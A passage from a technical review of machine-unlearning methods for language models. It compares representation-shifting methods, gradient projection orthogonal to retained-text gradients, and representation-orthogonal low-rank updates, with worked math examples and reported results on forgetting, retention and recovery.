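Starting at layer 20, this method left 34.1% of the targeted details and 30.4% of the others recoverable and kept the news score at 27.70. Starting at layer 16 or 24 left between 47% and 50% recoverable.

Keeping the news score intact is a clear improvement on RMU. It is less clear that the change should be moderate and start in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues report only three starting layers, and the best one is more than two thirds of the way through the network. They also changed both where the representations were moved and how far, and the news score may have held up because the destination was a natural one. Recovery was still more than twice that of the retrained model. The method also needs a copy of the model that was not trained on the private details, which a developer won't have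 if the model learned them in pretraining.

### Updates orthogonal to the retain gradients

If shared gradients cause the damage, a developer can remove the shared part before each update. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a projection that works alongside existing unlearning losses.

A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ alters the loss on a retained text with gradient $g_r$ by about $\langle g_r,\Delta\theta\rangle$. To first order, the loss therefore stays the same exactly when the update is perpendicular to $g_r$. Zhou and colleagues collect the gradients of a small batch of retained texts, build perpendicular unit vectors that span them, and put these into the columns of a matrix $U$. In its simplest form, the method then replaces the forget gradient $g_f$ with

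$$g_f - UU^{\top}g_f .$$

Suppose the retain gradient is $g_r=(1,0)$ and the forget gradient is $g_f=(3,4)$. Removing the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_r$ leaves the projected gradient $(0,4)$. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all steps of a given length perpendicular to $g_r$, a descent step along the projected gradient lowers the forget loss fastest. The full version also weights the coordinates to match the optimizer. The ordinary retain step is unchanged.

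The guarantee weakens as steps get longer. Suppose the retain loss is $\theta_1+\theta_2^2$ and the model is at the origin, where the gradient is $(1,0)$. A step along the second coordinate is orthogonal to this gradient, so it satisfies the condition. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01, but a step ten times as long raises it by 1, which is a hundred times as much.

This matters most for a model that already fits its retained data well. Its retain gradients are close to zero, so there is little first-order damage to prevent and most of the harm comes from the squared term. The small batch is another weakness, because the condition protects a retained text outside the batch only if that text's gradient lies in the span of the batch's gradients.

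Zhou and colleagues report that adding the projection to SimNPO improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31%, measured by extraction strength (how easily the model completes an answer from its first words). On MUSE, it improved forgetting by 46% and overlap with retained text by 17%. These are relative improvements, so their practical size depends on the starting scores. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the projection lowered accuracy by only 0.36%, or about seven of the 1,987 questions if the figure is in percentage points.

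### Orthogonality to representations, and the question of recovery

ReGLU applies the same principle to representations: it makes low-rank updates to the weights and keeps them orthogonal to the representations of retained text. A constraint on representations can be stricter than one on gradients. Let $h$ be a retained text's input to a weight matrix, and suppose that, as with Ronchetti's protected directions, $\Delta W\,h=0$, so that even a large update leaves the output for $h$ unchanged. The gradient for that matrix is $g\,h^{\top}$, and its inner product with the update is

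$$g^{\top}\Delta W\,h = 0 ,$$

so the update automatically satisfies the gradient condition too. The reverse isn't true, because the gradient condition only requires $\Delta W\,h$ to be perpendicular to $g$. The stricter constraint gives better protection but leaves less room for forgetting.

Neither kind of orthogonality ensures that the forgotten knowledge is gone, because an update of zero, which removes nothing, satisfies both conditions. Zhou and colleagues report gains mainly in what the unlearned model outputs, how well it keeps other material, and whether a membership attack can identify the forgotten text. These results don't measure how much of the knowledge a new probe or fine-tuning would recover.

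Results for related methods are mixed. Ronchetti's projection left almost all of Qwen3.5-4B's measured cybersecurity knowledge in place, while RepSelect resisted relearning well when it strongly shrank its update along retain-set directions. The difference may depend on which directions the facts to be forgotten have in common. If retained text also uses those directions, a projection that avoids them also removes an easy way for an attacker to reverse the update. If retained text doesn't use them, the projection leaves them in the update, and fine-tuning on a few of the facts could restore the rest.
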